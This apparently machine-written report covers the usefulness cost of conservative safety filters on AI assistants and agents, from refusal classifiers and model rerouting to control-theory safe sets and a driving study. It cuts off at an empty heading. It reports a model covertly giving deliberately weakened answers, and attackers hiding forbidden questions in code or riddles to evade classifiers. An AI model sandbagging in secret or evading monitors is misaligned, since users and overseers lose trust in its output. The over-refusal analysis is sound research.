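# Measuring the usefulness cost of conservative safety filters on AI assistants

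## What a safety filter does and what counts as its cost

A safety filter checks the requests an AI assistant receives, the answers it produces or the actions it is about to take, and blocks, changes or reroutes whatever it classifies as unsafe. Companies that offer assistants to the public use these filters to keep people from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to stop software agents from deleting files without being asked. No filter separates harmful from harmless cases perfectly. A conservative filter, set to intervene on slight suspicion, also stops harmless requests from students, doctors and programmers. A filter's usefulness cost is the value that users lose on legitimate requests because of it.

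Engineers first built safety filters for robots and other physical machines. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) extended the idea to conversational AI and divided a filter into three parts. A fallback policy aims only to avoid catastrophe. A monitor checks whether that fallback could still keep things safe after a proposed action. An intervention scheme allows the action if it passes the check and substitutes another if it does not. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the filter changes "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl" so that the child does not reach for a metal one. An assistant that ran only on its fallback policy would be safe but useless. Bajcsy and Fisac remark that if avoiding failure were the only aim, "we could simply not turn it on". Their ideal, the least-restrictive filter, overrides the assistant only at the last possible moment.

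### Where a filter can act

Commercial assistants usually run several filters at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists these filters for the Astra model's cybersecurity abilities: refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, detection of abuse in stored traffic, and monitors that can halt an agent during a task.

A developer can train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests until it does so by itself. The cost of these refusals is hard to measure because there is no separate component to switch off before asking the same question again. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI study, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training two variants of one model that differed only in their safety training.

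A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores text, and a developer can remove it without changing the assistant. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer as the assistant writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why the AI company Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Attackers had scattered a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code, or had told the model to answer in riddles that made no sense without the prompt.

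Checks on actions matter for agents, which run commands as well as writing text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's programming agent. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's approval, but the classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine before they run. A quick yes-or-no pass errs towards blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the quick pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the benign ones, compared with 0.4% for the two passes together. However, the full system also let through more dangerous actions. In a test set of only 52, it missed 17%, or about nine, while the quick pass alone missed 6.6%.

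### The forms the cost takes

Refusal is the most visible loss, but how much a user loses when a filter flags a request depends on what happens next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, gives an example. When a classifier flagged a request in the web or phone app, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. When the same request came through the programming interface, the default was to block it and state the reason, unless the developer had set up a fallback.

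The loss from this kind of rerouting is the gap between the two models on that question, which may be nothing for a simple query and large for a hard research problem. The loss can also extend to later questions because, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original message can trigger the filter again if it is still there. The filter also checks files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger it.

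Partial compliance means answering the safe part of a request and leaving out the rest. Yuan and colleagues trained for this by multiplying a score for safety by a score for helpfulness, so an unhelpful refusal scores low even when it is perfectly safe. A user who needed the missing part still goes without it, though the assistant may point to where it can be found.

Silent degradation is harder to count because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary one. Refusal rates don't include it, and users can't report it if they don't know about it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model at first gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI systems, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and the company apologised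 and replaced the hidden measure with visible rerouting. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes time to get right.

Finally, filters can cause delay and require extra computation. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including long tasks with no obvious link to security. In ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may have to review a paused action, while a task run through the API ends. A wrong block is less disruptive in Claude Code and usually leads to one retry, because the agent is told the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent turns to a human.

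Unlike the other losses, the extra computation also affects requests that no filter flags. Cunningham and colleagues put this overhead at 23% for an earlier generation of classifiers. Their exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than their version of that older system. They then cut its computation more than fortyfold, mainly by selecting the exchanges that need a closer look with a check that reuses the assistant's internal calculations and needs very little computation.

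### Usefulness cost and its baselines

Losses as different as these need a common definition. Usefulness cost is the average, over legitimate requests weighted by how often they occur, of the value without the filter minus the value with it:

$$C = \sum_i w_i \,(V_i^{\text{without}} - V_i^{\text{with}})$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of legitimate requests that are of kind $i$, and the shares add up to one. If the filter stops a fraction $f$ of legitimate requests, at an average loss of $L$ each, and adds an overhead of $k$ in time and money to every request, the sum reduces to $C = fL + k$.

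Suppose an ordinary answer is worth 1 and the filter stops one legitimate request in a thousand. If the filter refuses those requests outright, $fL$ is 0.001. If a weaker model answers them instead, and its answers keep 80% of the value, $fL$ drops to 0.0002. But an overhead that takes 0.1% off the value of every answer reduces total value as much as all the outright refusals combined, and a count of refusals would not include it.

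Weighting by frequency can also hide a severe loss to a small group. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the weaker model. The average was a fair description for most users but close to meaningless for a working biologist, so an account of the cost has to give the figure for such groups separately. Value is also hard to quantify. Yuan and colleagues had a model grade helpfulness from 1 to 4 and averaged the grades only over answers judged safe. This separates helpfulness from safety, but the averages for two models then cover different sets of answers.

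Applying this definition also requires choosing what "without" the filter means. The most natural baseline is the same model with no filter. Fable 5 has such a counterpart in Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but with some of the safeguards lifted for vetted partners. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers did not trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they did. Outsiders have found the comparison harder to make. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model, and that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

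A filter's cost can also be measured against a better filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Comparing the launch filter with this classifier captures only the losses that more careful work could have avoided, and leaves out those that both filters impose.

A filtered release can also be compared with no release at all. Anthropic defended its very broad launch filter this way, arguing that holding the model back until the classifiers improved would have kept it from everyone for weeks or months. Against that baseline, the filter's usefulness cost is negative, since people outside biology got a model they would otherwise not have had. The argument depends on whether Anthropic really would have waited. There is some reason to believe so, as it had released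 an earlier model of the same class only to a limited group in April 2026. However, a developer that picks this baseline will always find that its filter has little usefulness cost.

For agents, the realistic alternative to an automatic filter is often a person clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, people using the automatic check shipped about 25% more code changes. The filter therefore seems to make agents more useful than manual approval does, even if it leaves them less useful than they would be with no checks. However, teams that chose the feature may already have differed from the rest.

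### Four outcomes and the base rate

A filter can flag a harmful request, miss a harmful request, flag a legitimate one or let a legitimate one pass. In this report, "positive" means "flagged as unsafe", so a false positive is a legitimate request that the filter stops. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones.

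| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

This table gives three rates that people easily confuse. The refusal rate is the share of all requests that the filter stops, rightly or wrongly, which here is 0.11%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it stops, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 95 out of 1,095, or just under 9%. More than nine in ten of the requests this filter stops are therefore legitimate, even though it stops only one legitimate request in a thousand.

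The reason is the base rate, the share of harmful requests in the traffic. With base rate $\pi$, detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If one request in a hundred were harmful instead of one in ten thousand, the same filter would make about 9,500 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, and its precision would be 91%. To reach even 50% precision at the original base rate, the designers would have to cut false positives to roughly one in 10,500 legitimate requests without losing any detection. Low precision does not by itself prove that the filter's threshold is wrong, because stopping 95 grave harms may justify a thousand small losses.

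Published figures are often refusal rates, because a company can count the requests its filter blocked without deciding which were harmful. Cunningham and colleagues report that the older classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic and theirs refused 0.05%. When harmful requests are rare, the refusal rate is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate, but it gives no information about precision.

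A false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. If errors were independent, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions would wrongly block at least one action in about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions each. At Gusto, whose engineers use Claude Code in this mode, about 10% of sessions contain a denial, right or wrong.

### Who counts as a legitimate user

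To use the table, someone must first sort the requests into harmful and legitimate. That takes judgement when a request is dual-use, meaning that its answer could serve either purpose. Yuan and colleagues describe a user who asks for the current, wire length and circuit resistance needed to ignite a small amount of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. OpenAI's older model o3 answered in full, but it flatly refused when the request for the same figures was worded as a demand to be told how to light a pyrogen at a distance. GPT-5, which was trained for partial compliance, withheld the figures even on the milder wording. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

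Whether GPT-5 made an error there depends on what the label describes. If it describes the sender's purpose, withholding the figures was a false positive for a licensed pyrotechnician but not for a bomb-maker who typed the same words. If it describes what the answer would make possible, the model was right to withhold the figures from both. Yuan and colleagues assigned intent from the prompt alone, called the result "relatively subjective", and noted that they labelled conservatively, marking some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

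Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive when the content falls outside the scope it has set for the classifier. It defines that scope by topic and includes professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic itself notes that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they hope to prevent, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. When the filter stops a scientist doing such work, Anthropic counts the flag as correct, but the scientist loses just as much as any wrongly flagged user. Usefulness cost, as defined above, includes that loss. If a developer widened its scope so that 400 of the 1,000 wrong flags in the table counted as correct, the false positive rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.06% and precision would rise from 9% to 45%, but the same people would still not get answers.

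## How control theory defines an over-cautious filter

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines, defines exactly when an intervention is necessary, and therefore when it is unnecessary. An engineer can often calculate whether a filter was right to intervene in the control of a car or a robot, whereas people can disagree about whether a filter was right to stop a question to a chatbot.

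### Failure sets, safe sets and safety values

The definition starts from a failure set $\mathcal{F}$, the set of states that the machine must never enter, such as a car touching another car. A state includes speed and heading as well as position. A machine outside the failure set can still be unsafe. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot may be some distance from an obstacle but moving too fast to avoid it.

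Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore define a safe set as a group of states outside the failure set in which the right steering can keep the machine for ever. A parked car is a very small safe set. The largest one, the maximal safe set, contains every state from which the machine can still avoid failure:

$$\Omega^* = \{x : \text{some way of steering from } x \text{ never enters } \mathcal{F}\}$$

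To find this set, engineers calculate a safety value for each state. They first choose a margin $\ell(x)$, usually the distance to the failure set, which is negative inside it. The safety value is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller steers as safely as possible from now on:

$$V_s(x) = \max_{\text{steering}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(x(t)), \qquad \Omega^* = \{x : V_s(x) \ge 0\}$$

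If the safety value is negative, even the best steering ends in failure. Wind, a slippery road or errors in the model can also affect how the machine moves. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts a state as safe only if the best steering avoids failure under the worst such disturbance.

### A braking example

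Take a car that approaches a stationary queue of traffic at 20 m/s, with no room to swerve and brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s². Let $D$ be the distance to the queue, $v$ the speed and $b$ the braking rate. The safest thing the car can do is brake fully at once. It then covers another $v^2/2b$ metres, and the distance left over is its safety value:

$$V_s = D - \frac{v^2}{2b} = D - \frac{400}{16} = D - 25$$

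If the filter's designers assume the brakes provide only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the calculated stopping distance doubles to 50 m, and the filter takes over at that distance when it could have waited until 25 m.

| Distance to the queue | Actual safety value | Value the filter calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | +35 m | +10 m | The car drives on |
| 40 m | +15 m | −10 m | Unnecessary intervention |
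| 20 m | −5 m | −30 m | The car can no longer avoid a crash |

Every intervention between 50 and 25 m from the queue is unnecessary. If the driver meant to stop behind the queue, the driver loses 1.25 seconds, because braking at 4 m/s² from 50 m takes 5 seconds, while driving on for 25 m and then braking at 8 m/s² takes 3.75. If the queue moves off while the car is still 30 m away, the filter has slowed the car unnecessarily. However, the same filter would be exactly right on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

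The filter applies the safety value at every step. If $\Delta(x,a)$ is the monitor's figure for the value that would remain after the proposed action $a$, with the fallback in charge from there, the intervention rule is:

$$\phi(x,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \Delta(x,a) \ge 0 \\ \text{fallback}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a filter with the correct figure for the brakes makes this choice ten times a second. At 20 m/s, the car covers 2 m between checks. When the car is 28 m from the queue, driving on would leave it at 26 m with a value of +1, so the filter allows it. At the next check, driving on would leave it at 24 m with a value of −1, so the filter brakes fully and the car stops 1 m short of the queue.

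Switching between the driver and the fallback in this way interferes as rarely as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can produce jerky motion when a controller keeps pushing towards the boundary. Many filters instead substitute the permitted action closest to the proposed one. They intervene earlier and more gently, which raises the intervention rate and lowers the intervention magnitude. The ranking of two filters can therefore depend on which of these measures is used.

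### Where conservatism comes from

A filter can rely only on states that its designers have shown to be safe, and this certified set may be smaller than the maximal one. For the car, the boundary of the maximal set is a curve, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Designers who wanted a simpler rule could require a constant time gap instead. For speeds up to 20 m/s, the shortest time gap that full braking can always preserve is 2.5 seconds. This rule is safe, but at 10 m/s it requires 25 m when the car needs only 6.25 m to stop. For complicated machines, designers generally have to approximate the maximal set. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) note in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that solving the equations for this set is typically practical only for systems with fewer than six state variables.

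A weak fallback has a similar effect. If the filter's emergency manoeuvre is gentle braking at 4 m/s², the filter has to start braking at 50 m, even if the designers know that harder braking is possible. Bajcsy and Fisac observe that, in general, a less effective fallback can guarantee safety from a smaller set of states, so the filter has to intervene more often to stay inside that set.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, describe a subtler version of this problem. Many filters allow an action only if the fallback would still work a moment later, even when continuing normally would be safe. In one simulation, a car's own lane was clear and its fallback was to move to an empty lane further over, with another vehicle moving in the lane between. Two of the three filters compared made the lane change unnecessarily. The third also checked whether the car could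 drive on for up to six seconds and change lanes safely then, and it kept the car in its lane. In another simulation, a robot had to get down a narrow hallway past a moving obstacle, and its fallback was to hide in a side pocket. The first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached its goal. A filter can therefore prevent a task from being completed without making a single large correction.

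The remaining source of over-caution is pessimism about what people will do. If the queue is replaced by one car, also travelling at 20 m/s and with equally good brakes, and the car behind reacts instantly, the two stopping distances cancel out and almost any gap is safe. If the designers allow for the car in front stopping dead, the filter needs the full 25 m. Bajcsy and Fisac represent this choice as a set of allowable human actions. The largest set contains everything a person could do, and narrower sets exclude behaviour the designers consider unreasonable. They note that engineers without good models of people have usually chosen rigidly pessimistic assumptions, which make their machines over-cautious even in ordinary encounters.

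Designers also add caution on purpose. Wabersich and colleagues built a filter with a single setting $s$ between 0 and 1, which limits how fast the safety margin $h$ may shrink from one step to the next:

$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1-s)\,h(\text{now})$$

At $s = 1$ the filter only prevents the machine from crossing the boundary. At $s = 0.1$ the margin may fall by no more than a tenth per step, so the filter begins to correct the controller while the machine is still far from danger. Wabersich and colleagues recommend low settings for machines with noisy sensors or slow actuators. Some interventions that look unnecessary in a perfect simulation protect against differences between the simulation and the real machine.

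### Measuring restrictiveness

The least-restrictive filter has none of these faults. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define it through the set of safe actions in each state, which are the actions after which every possible next state is still in the maximal safe set:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(x) = \{a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\}$$

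A perfect filter leaves a proposed action alone if it belongs to this set of safe actions, and otherwise replaces it with one that does. It is the least restrictive filter that can rule out failure under the stated assumptions, but some of its interventions will still prove unnecessary in hindsight. For example, it will sometimes brake for a queue of traffic that would have moved off in time.

Real filters can be compared with this ideal or with each other. Kim and colleagues compared filters by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which each filter leaves the controller's action unchanged. They proved that the filter that looked several seconds ahead is inactive in every state where one of the other two filters is inactive, and their simulations showed that it is also inactive in some other states. They could rank this pair without calculating the maximal safe set, but the ranking doesn't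 show how far either filter is from the ideal.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, came closer to an absolute measure. In a simple driving simulator where they could approximate the ideal filter, they counted how often a monitor flagged an action as unsafe although the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe afterwards. This is a false positive rate in this report's terms, but they call it a false negative rate because "positive" means safe in their paper.

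For more complicated machines, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, offer a probabilistic measure. Their filter simulates the proposed action and then tries $N$ randomly drawn sequences of later actions. If at least one sequence is safe, the filter allows the proposal. Otherwise it uses a safe sequence stored earlier. They call the filter $\epsilon$-restrictive if an intervention implies that safe sequences are rare:

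$$\text{if the filter intervenes, then } \Pr(\text{a randomly drawn sequence is safe}) \le \epsilon$$

An $\epsilon$ of zero corresponds to the least-restrictive case. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\beta$ if the number of samples satisfies

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\right)$$

With $\beta$ set to $10^{-16}$, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 requires 757 samples and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 requires 7,569.

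This measure is limited because it depends on how the filter draws its samples. Park and colleagues tested two sampling methods over a grid of positions in the same obstacle course. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, one filter intervened at 4,672 positions and the other at 5,730, because the second method concentrated its samples around a single route. Some of these interventions were necessary, but at least 1,058 of the second filter's were not, since the first filter found a safe way out of those positions. Taking ten times as many samples reduced the counts only to 4,549 and 5,601. Both filters met the same guarantee, and Park and colleagues accept that it cannot serve as an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

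### What a perfect filter costs a learner

Engineers have often assumed that a safety filter must make a machine worse at its job. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter need not. Their theorem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing them, to collect more reward. Their benchmark is the best policy that never fails:

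$$\max_{\text{policy}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(x_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[x_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t] = 1$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Solving this directly is difficult because the learner would have to satisfy the constraint while it is still learning. Oh and colleagues studied an alternative in which the learner has no information about safety. It can propose any action, the filter corrects the unsafe proposals, and the learner receives the reward for the corrected action.

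The best achievable reward is the same in both problems. By definition, the perfect filter always executes an action from $A_{\text{safe}}(x)$, and the learner can obtain any action in that set by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action. Because this holds in every state, the best long-run reward satisfies the same equation in both problems, and that equation has only one solution. If training in the filtered problem stops slightly short of the optimum, the resulting policy falls short of the best safe policy by at most the same amount.

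The theorem requires a perfect filter that does not change over time and stays in place after training. Training must start inside the maximal safe set, and the learning algorithm must converge. The rewards must be bounded, and both the rewards and the behaviour of the environment must stay fixed. Oh and colleagues could not fully meet these conditions in their simulated tasks, whose observations had 40 and 72 dimensions, and used learned approximations of the perfect filter instead.

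Under these conditions, the mere presence of a filter cannot explain a loss measured in an experiment. The filter may have certified too small a set. The same proof then shows that the learner reaches the best policy within that set, and the difference between this optimum and the optimum for the larger set it could have certified is the performance lost to conservatism. The controller may instead have learned without the filter, as an AI model does when its developer adds a classifier only after training. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such controllers kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept overriding them, which made the machine swing back and forth. Training may also have stopped too early.

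The comparison may also be unfair, because the theorem guarantees only the reward of the best safe policy, and an unfiltered controller that takes risks may earn more. The usefulness cost counts only legitimate uses, so it excludes the time a racing driver could save by accepting an occasional crash. The theorem also leaves out the time and computation the filter needs. In the formula $C = fL + k$ from the previous section, a perfect filter reduces $fL$ to zero but leaves $k$ unchanged.

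### From braking to conversation

To apply this framework to conversations, Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's values, which the AI should serve as well as it can, from their critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined, which the AI must never violate. The state is the AI's internal representation of the conversation, and an action can be its next sentence. The failure set contains the internal states in which the AI judges that someone's critical need may have been violated.

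Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways for the system to learn what those needs are. Developers can write rules for everyone. A model can draw on common sense about universal dangers such as electrocution. Users can state individual needs, such as a severe allergy, or the system can infer them from a person's behaviour over time.

The maximal safe set then contains every point in a conversation from which some strategy for the AI avoids failure whatever the person does, within the allowable human actions. Its safety value has an additional minimum:

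$$V_s(z) = \max_{\text{AI strategy}} \; \min_{\text{human behaviour}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(z_t)$$

Here $z$ is the AI's internal state. The calculation treats the conversation as a game against a virtual adversary that always picks the most harmful of the person's allowed responses. For the child who asks for help with food, that response is to microwave a metal bowl, and a warning given afterwards might come too late.

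Bajcsy and Fisac proved that such a filter keeps the conversation out of the failure set, whatever the underlying AI model. The guarantee holds if the conversation starts in a state from which the fallback works, the monitor accurately predicts whether the fallback will succeed, and the person stays within the allowable actions. Refusal is only one possible fallback, and often a poor one. Pandya and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, note that an AI can cause a crash by refusing to steer a car that is heading for an obstacle.

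Their follow-up gives an example of a safety value for a software agent. In a simulated online shop, the agent had to keep a cart under $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart contains $80 of goods and the five most expensive items add up to $35. Removing them leaves $45, so the safety value is +$5 and the agent can still succeed. If they add up to only $25, removing them leaves $55, so the agent is certain to fail even before checkout. The cart is $30 over budget in both cases, so, as with the car, the present margin alone does not determine whether the agent can still avoid failure.

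### Where the analogy fails

The shop works as an example because its rules are known and a total above $50 is plainly a failure. Pandya and colleagues' method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably and a safety specification that stays fixed. They list both requirements as limitations, and a general-purpose assistant meets neither.

An open-ended conversation has no equation like the one for stopping distance, so the monitor has to be a learned model. Bajcsy and Fisac expect such systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Without the true safety value, nobody can determine which of an assistant's refusals are equivalent to braking between 50 and 25 m. An assistant should be easier to stop than a car if the only danger is what its answer contains, because it can withhold the next sentence at any moment. Its stopping distance is then zero, and a least-restrictive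 filter could let it discuss a worrying topic freely and stop it only before the sentence that would do harm. But developers often cannot identify that sentence in advance, so some launch with a filter that covers a whole topic, which is like braking at 50 m because the car's stopping distance is unknown.

People disagree about what belongs in an assistant's failure set, as the pyrogen question showed, whereas engineers rarely disagree about whether two cars have collided. The choice of failure set affects which refusals count as unnecessary. Bajcsy and Fisac built theirs around the needs of the person in the conversation. Filters against biological weapons protect other people from that person, so their failure set must include harm to strangers, which often occurs long after the conversation ends.

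Asking a model to judge what counts as failure can also make the failure set very large. Bajcsy and Fisac gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot tells a user whose parents are out to cover a bowl of popcorn kernels with a plate and microwave it for four minutes. Asked whether the user might have been harmed, GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe, that steam could build up under the plate and that four minutes might be too long. These objections are reasonable, and Bajcsy and Fisac present them as anecdotal evidence that models can recognise common-sense hazards. But a model that looks for possible harm could raise similar objections to most recipes, and a filter that treated every such objection as a failure would stop most cooking advice.

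The hardest difference to repair is that some users really are adversaries. In the mathematics, designers use an imagined adversary to find the worst case, and they restrict the human actions it can include so that the filter remains useful. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest excluding, for example, people who knowingly do something harmful. This is sensible for the microwave, but in a case of deliberate misuse it excludes the person the filter is there to stop. The guarantee also depends on the monitor being accurate, and real attackers look for inputs that it misjudges.

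If the designers instead allow for malicious users, the filter judges every dual-use request by its worst case. Someone might misuse the answer, so the safety value is negative and even the least-restrictive filter refuses everyone. It does so whether one sender in two is malicious or one in ten thousand, because a worst-case calculation does not use the base rate. Bajcsy and Fisac count this as a strength, since the filter does not need to estimate how likely each kind of behaviour is. That is usually a strength for a car avoiding a collision, but for an assistant whose users are nearly all legitimate, the calculation gives no weight to the people the filter turns away.

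## Driving and agent tasks run with and without a filter

The most direct way to measure how much a filter reduces usefulness is to run the same task with the filter on and with it off. The difference includes the effects of a small certified set, a weak fallback or any other fault in the design, and measuring it doesn't require calculating a maximal safe set. Researchers have done this with human drivers, simulated pilots, language models that steer cars, and software agents that handle email and bank payments.

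### The paired design

In a paired design, experimenters keep the agent, the instructions and the starting conditions the same and change only the filter. Each task then serves as its own baseline. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmless tasks and completes 70 without a filter and 60 with one:

| | Completed with the filter | Not completed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without the filter | 58 | 12 |
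| Not completed without the filter | 2 | 28 |

The agent lost 12 tasks and gained 2. Gains can occur because a filter sometimes stops an honest mistake, and because language models choose their words partly at random and may succeed on a second attempt anyway. If $a$ is the number of tasks lost, $b$ the number gained and $n$ the total, the net loss and its standard error (roughly, how far chance alone might shift it) are:

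$$\text{loss} = \frac{a-b}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Here the loss is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6. If the experimenters had run each condition on a different set of 100 tasks, the standard error would have been 6.7 points, because one set might have been harder than the other.

Failures and successes need separate counts because a run can end in neither. For example, a car may stop partway to its destination without crashing.

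During the filtered run, the experimenters also record how often and how strongly the filter intervenes. If $u_t$ is the action proposed at step $t$ and $\tilde u_t$ the action the machine carries out, then:

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{\text{steps where } \tilde u_t \neq u_t}{\text{all steps}}, \qquad \text{intervention magnitude} = \lVert \tilde u_t - u_t \rVert$$

Both describe what the filter does to the inputs, and neither is in itself a loss of usefulness. The filtered and unfiltered runs diverge after the first intervention, so only their outcomes can be compared.

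Pairing runs is harder with human subjects because they improve with practice. A driver who does the unfiltered run first will do better in the filtered run regardless of the filter. Researchers therefore usually test each filter on a different group, after first measuring everyone without a filter.

### A racing study with 83 drivers

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test two filters in a realistic racing simulator. The 83 unpaid volunteers were university staff and students. On average they rated their experience just above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant they had driven but never raced. Each drove a BMW racing car around the Silverstone circuit with one slower car to overtake. Leaving the track or touching the other car counted as a failure, and the driver's car then restarted from a standstill.

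Both filters used the same learned estimate of the safety value, so they differed only in how they intervened. The last-resort filter did nothing until the value reached zero, then took full control of the steering, throttle and brake. The smooth filter looked for the input closest to the driver's own that would keep the value from falling by more than 30% in one step (a thirtieth of a second). It therefore acted earlier, but usually only adjusted the driver's input. With either filter, arrows on the screen showed the driver the direction and size of each correction.

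Everyone drove three sessions. The first and third lasted five minutes each and had no filter. In the second, which lasted ten minutes, 29 people had the smooth filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had none. All of them knew they might receive AI assistance, so the unassisted group also controlled for the effect of expecting help. After each session, the drivers rated their safety, control, smoothness and satisfaction by responding to pairs of opposite statements, such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" and a statement that the car had sometimes not done what they wanted.

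The group with the smooth filter had almost no failures, and significantly fewer per minute than the unassisted group. It also left the track less often and had fewer collisions than the last-resort group, but those differences were too small to rule out chance. Neither filter clearly reduced collisions compared with no filter. One reason, Oh and colleagues suggest, is that they had trained the filters to treat the other car as ordinary traffic, because a filter that expected a deliberate side-swipe would have made overtaking impossible.

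The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of driving time and the last-resort filter during 19.7%. But the smooth filter changed the driver's inputs less on average, by 0.184 compared with 0.305 for the last-resort filter, on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1. It is unclear from the paper whether these averages cover all driving time or only the interventions, so the table shows calculations for both.

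| | Smooth filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Reported average change | 0.184 | 0.305 |
| If the average covers only interventions: change averaged over all driving | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| If the average covers all driving: change per intervention | 0.61 | 1.55 |

On the first reading, the two filters did about the same amount of correcting overall, and on the second, the smooth filter did 40% less. But the smooth filter intervened about one and a half times as often, so comparing only intervention rates would have made it look more intrusive.

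Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and found the drive smoother. The last-resort group rated control and smoothness lower in the second session than in the first. The smooth-filter group was also significantly more satisfied than both other groups.

The evidence that the smooth filter did not reduce drivers' control is weaker. The unassisted drivers gave the highest ratings for both control and smoothness. Oh and colleagues conclude that the filter did not compromise either, because its group's ratings were not significantly lower, but a comparison between groups of 25 and 29 people could easily miss a modest loss. Their finding that drivers rated the last-resort filter as less predictable than no filter deserves little weight, because answers to the two statements meant to measure predictability were barely consistent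 with each other. They scored 0.175 on a consistency scale where researchers usually want at least 0.7.

Lap times are the closest thing to a measure of usefulness. In the second session, only the smooth-filter group averaged under three minutes, though the differences between groups were not significant. Lap times also depend on safety as well as speed, because drivers had to restart from a standstill after every failure. A filter could slow a driver in every corner and still improve the average lap time by preventing a few restarts.

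Both filtered groups became slower in the third session, once their filter was off, while the unassisted drivers kept improving and ended slightly ahead. These differences were not significant either, but Oh and colleagues suspect that some drivers had relied on the filter and learned less.

They also tested ten settings of the smooth filter, using a racing program instead of human drivers. Stricter limits on how fast the safety value could fall made the drive smoother but changed the driver's inputs more. The researchers had chosen the study's setting as a compromise by trying the filter themselves, and it later scored best on an index that weighted smoothness and control measures equally.

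### A filter that is active most of the time

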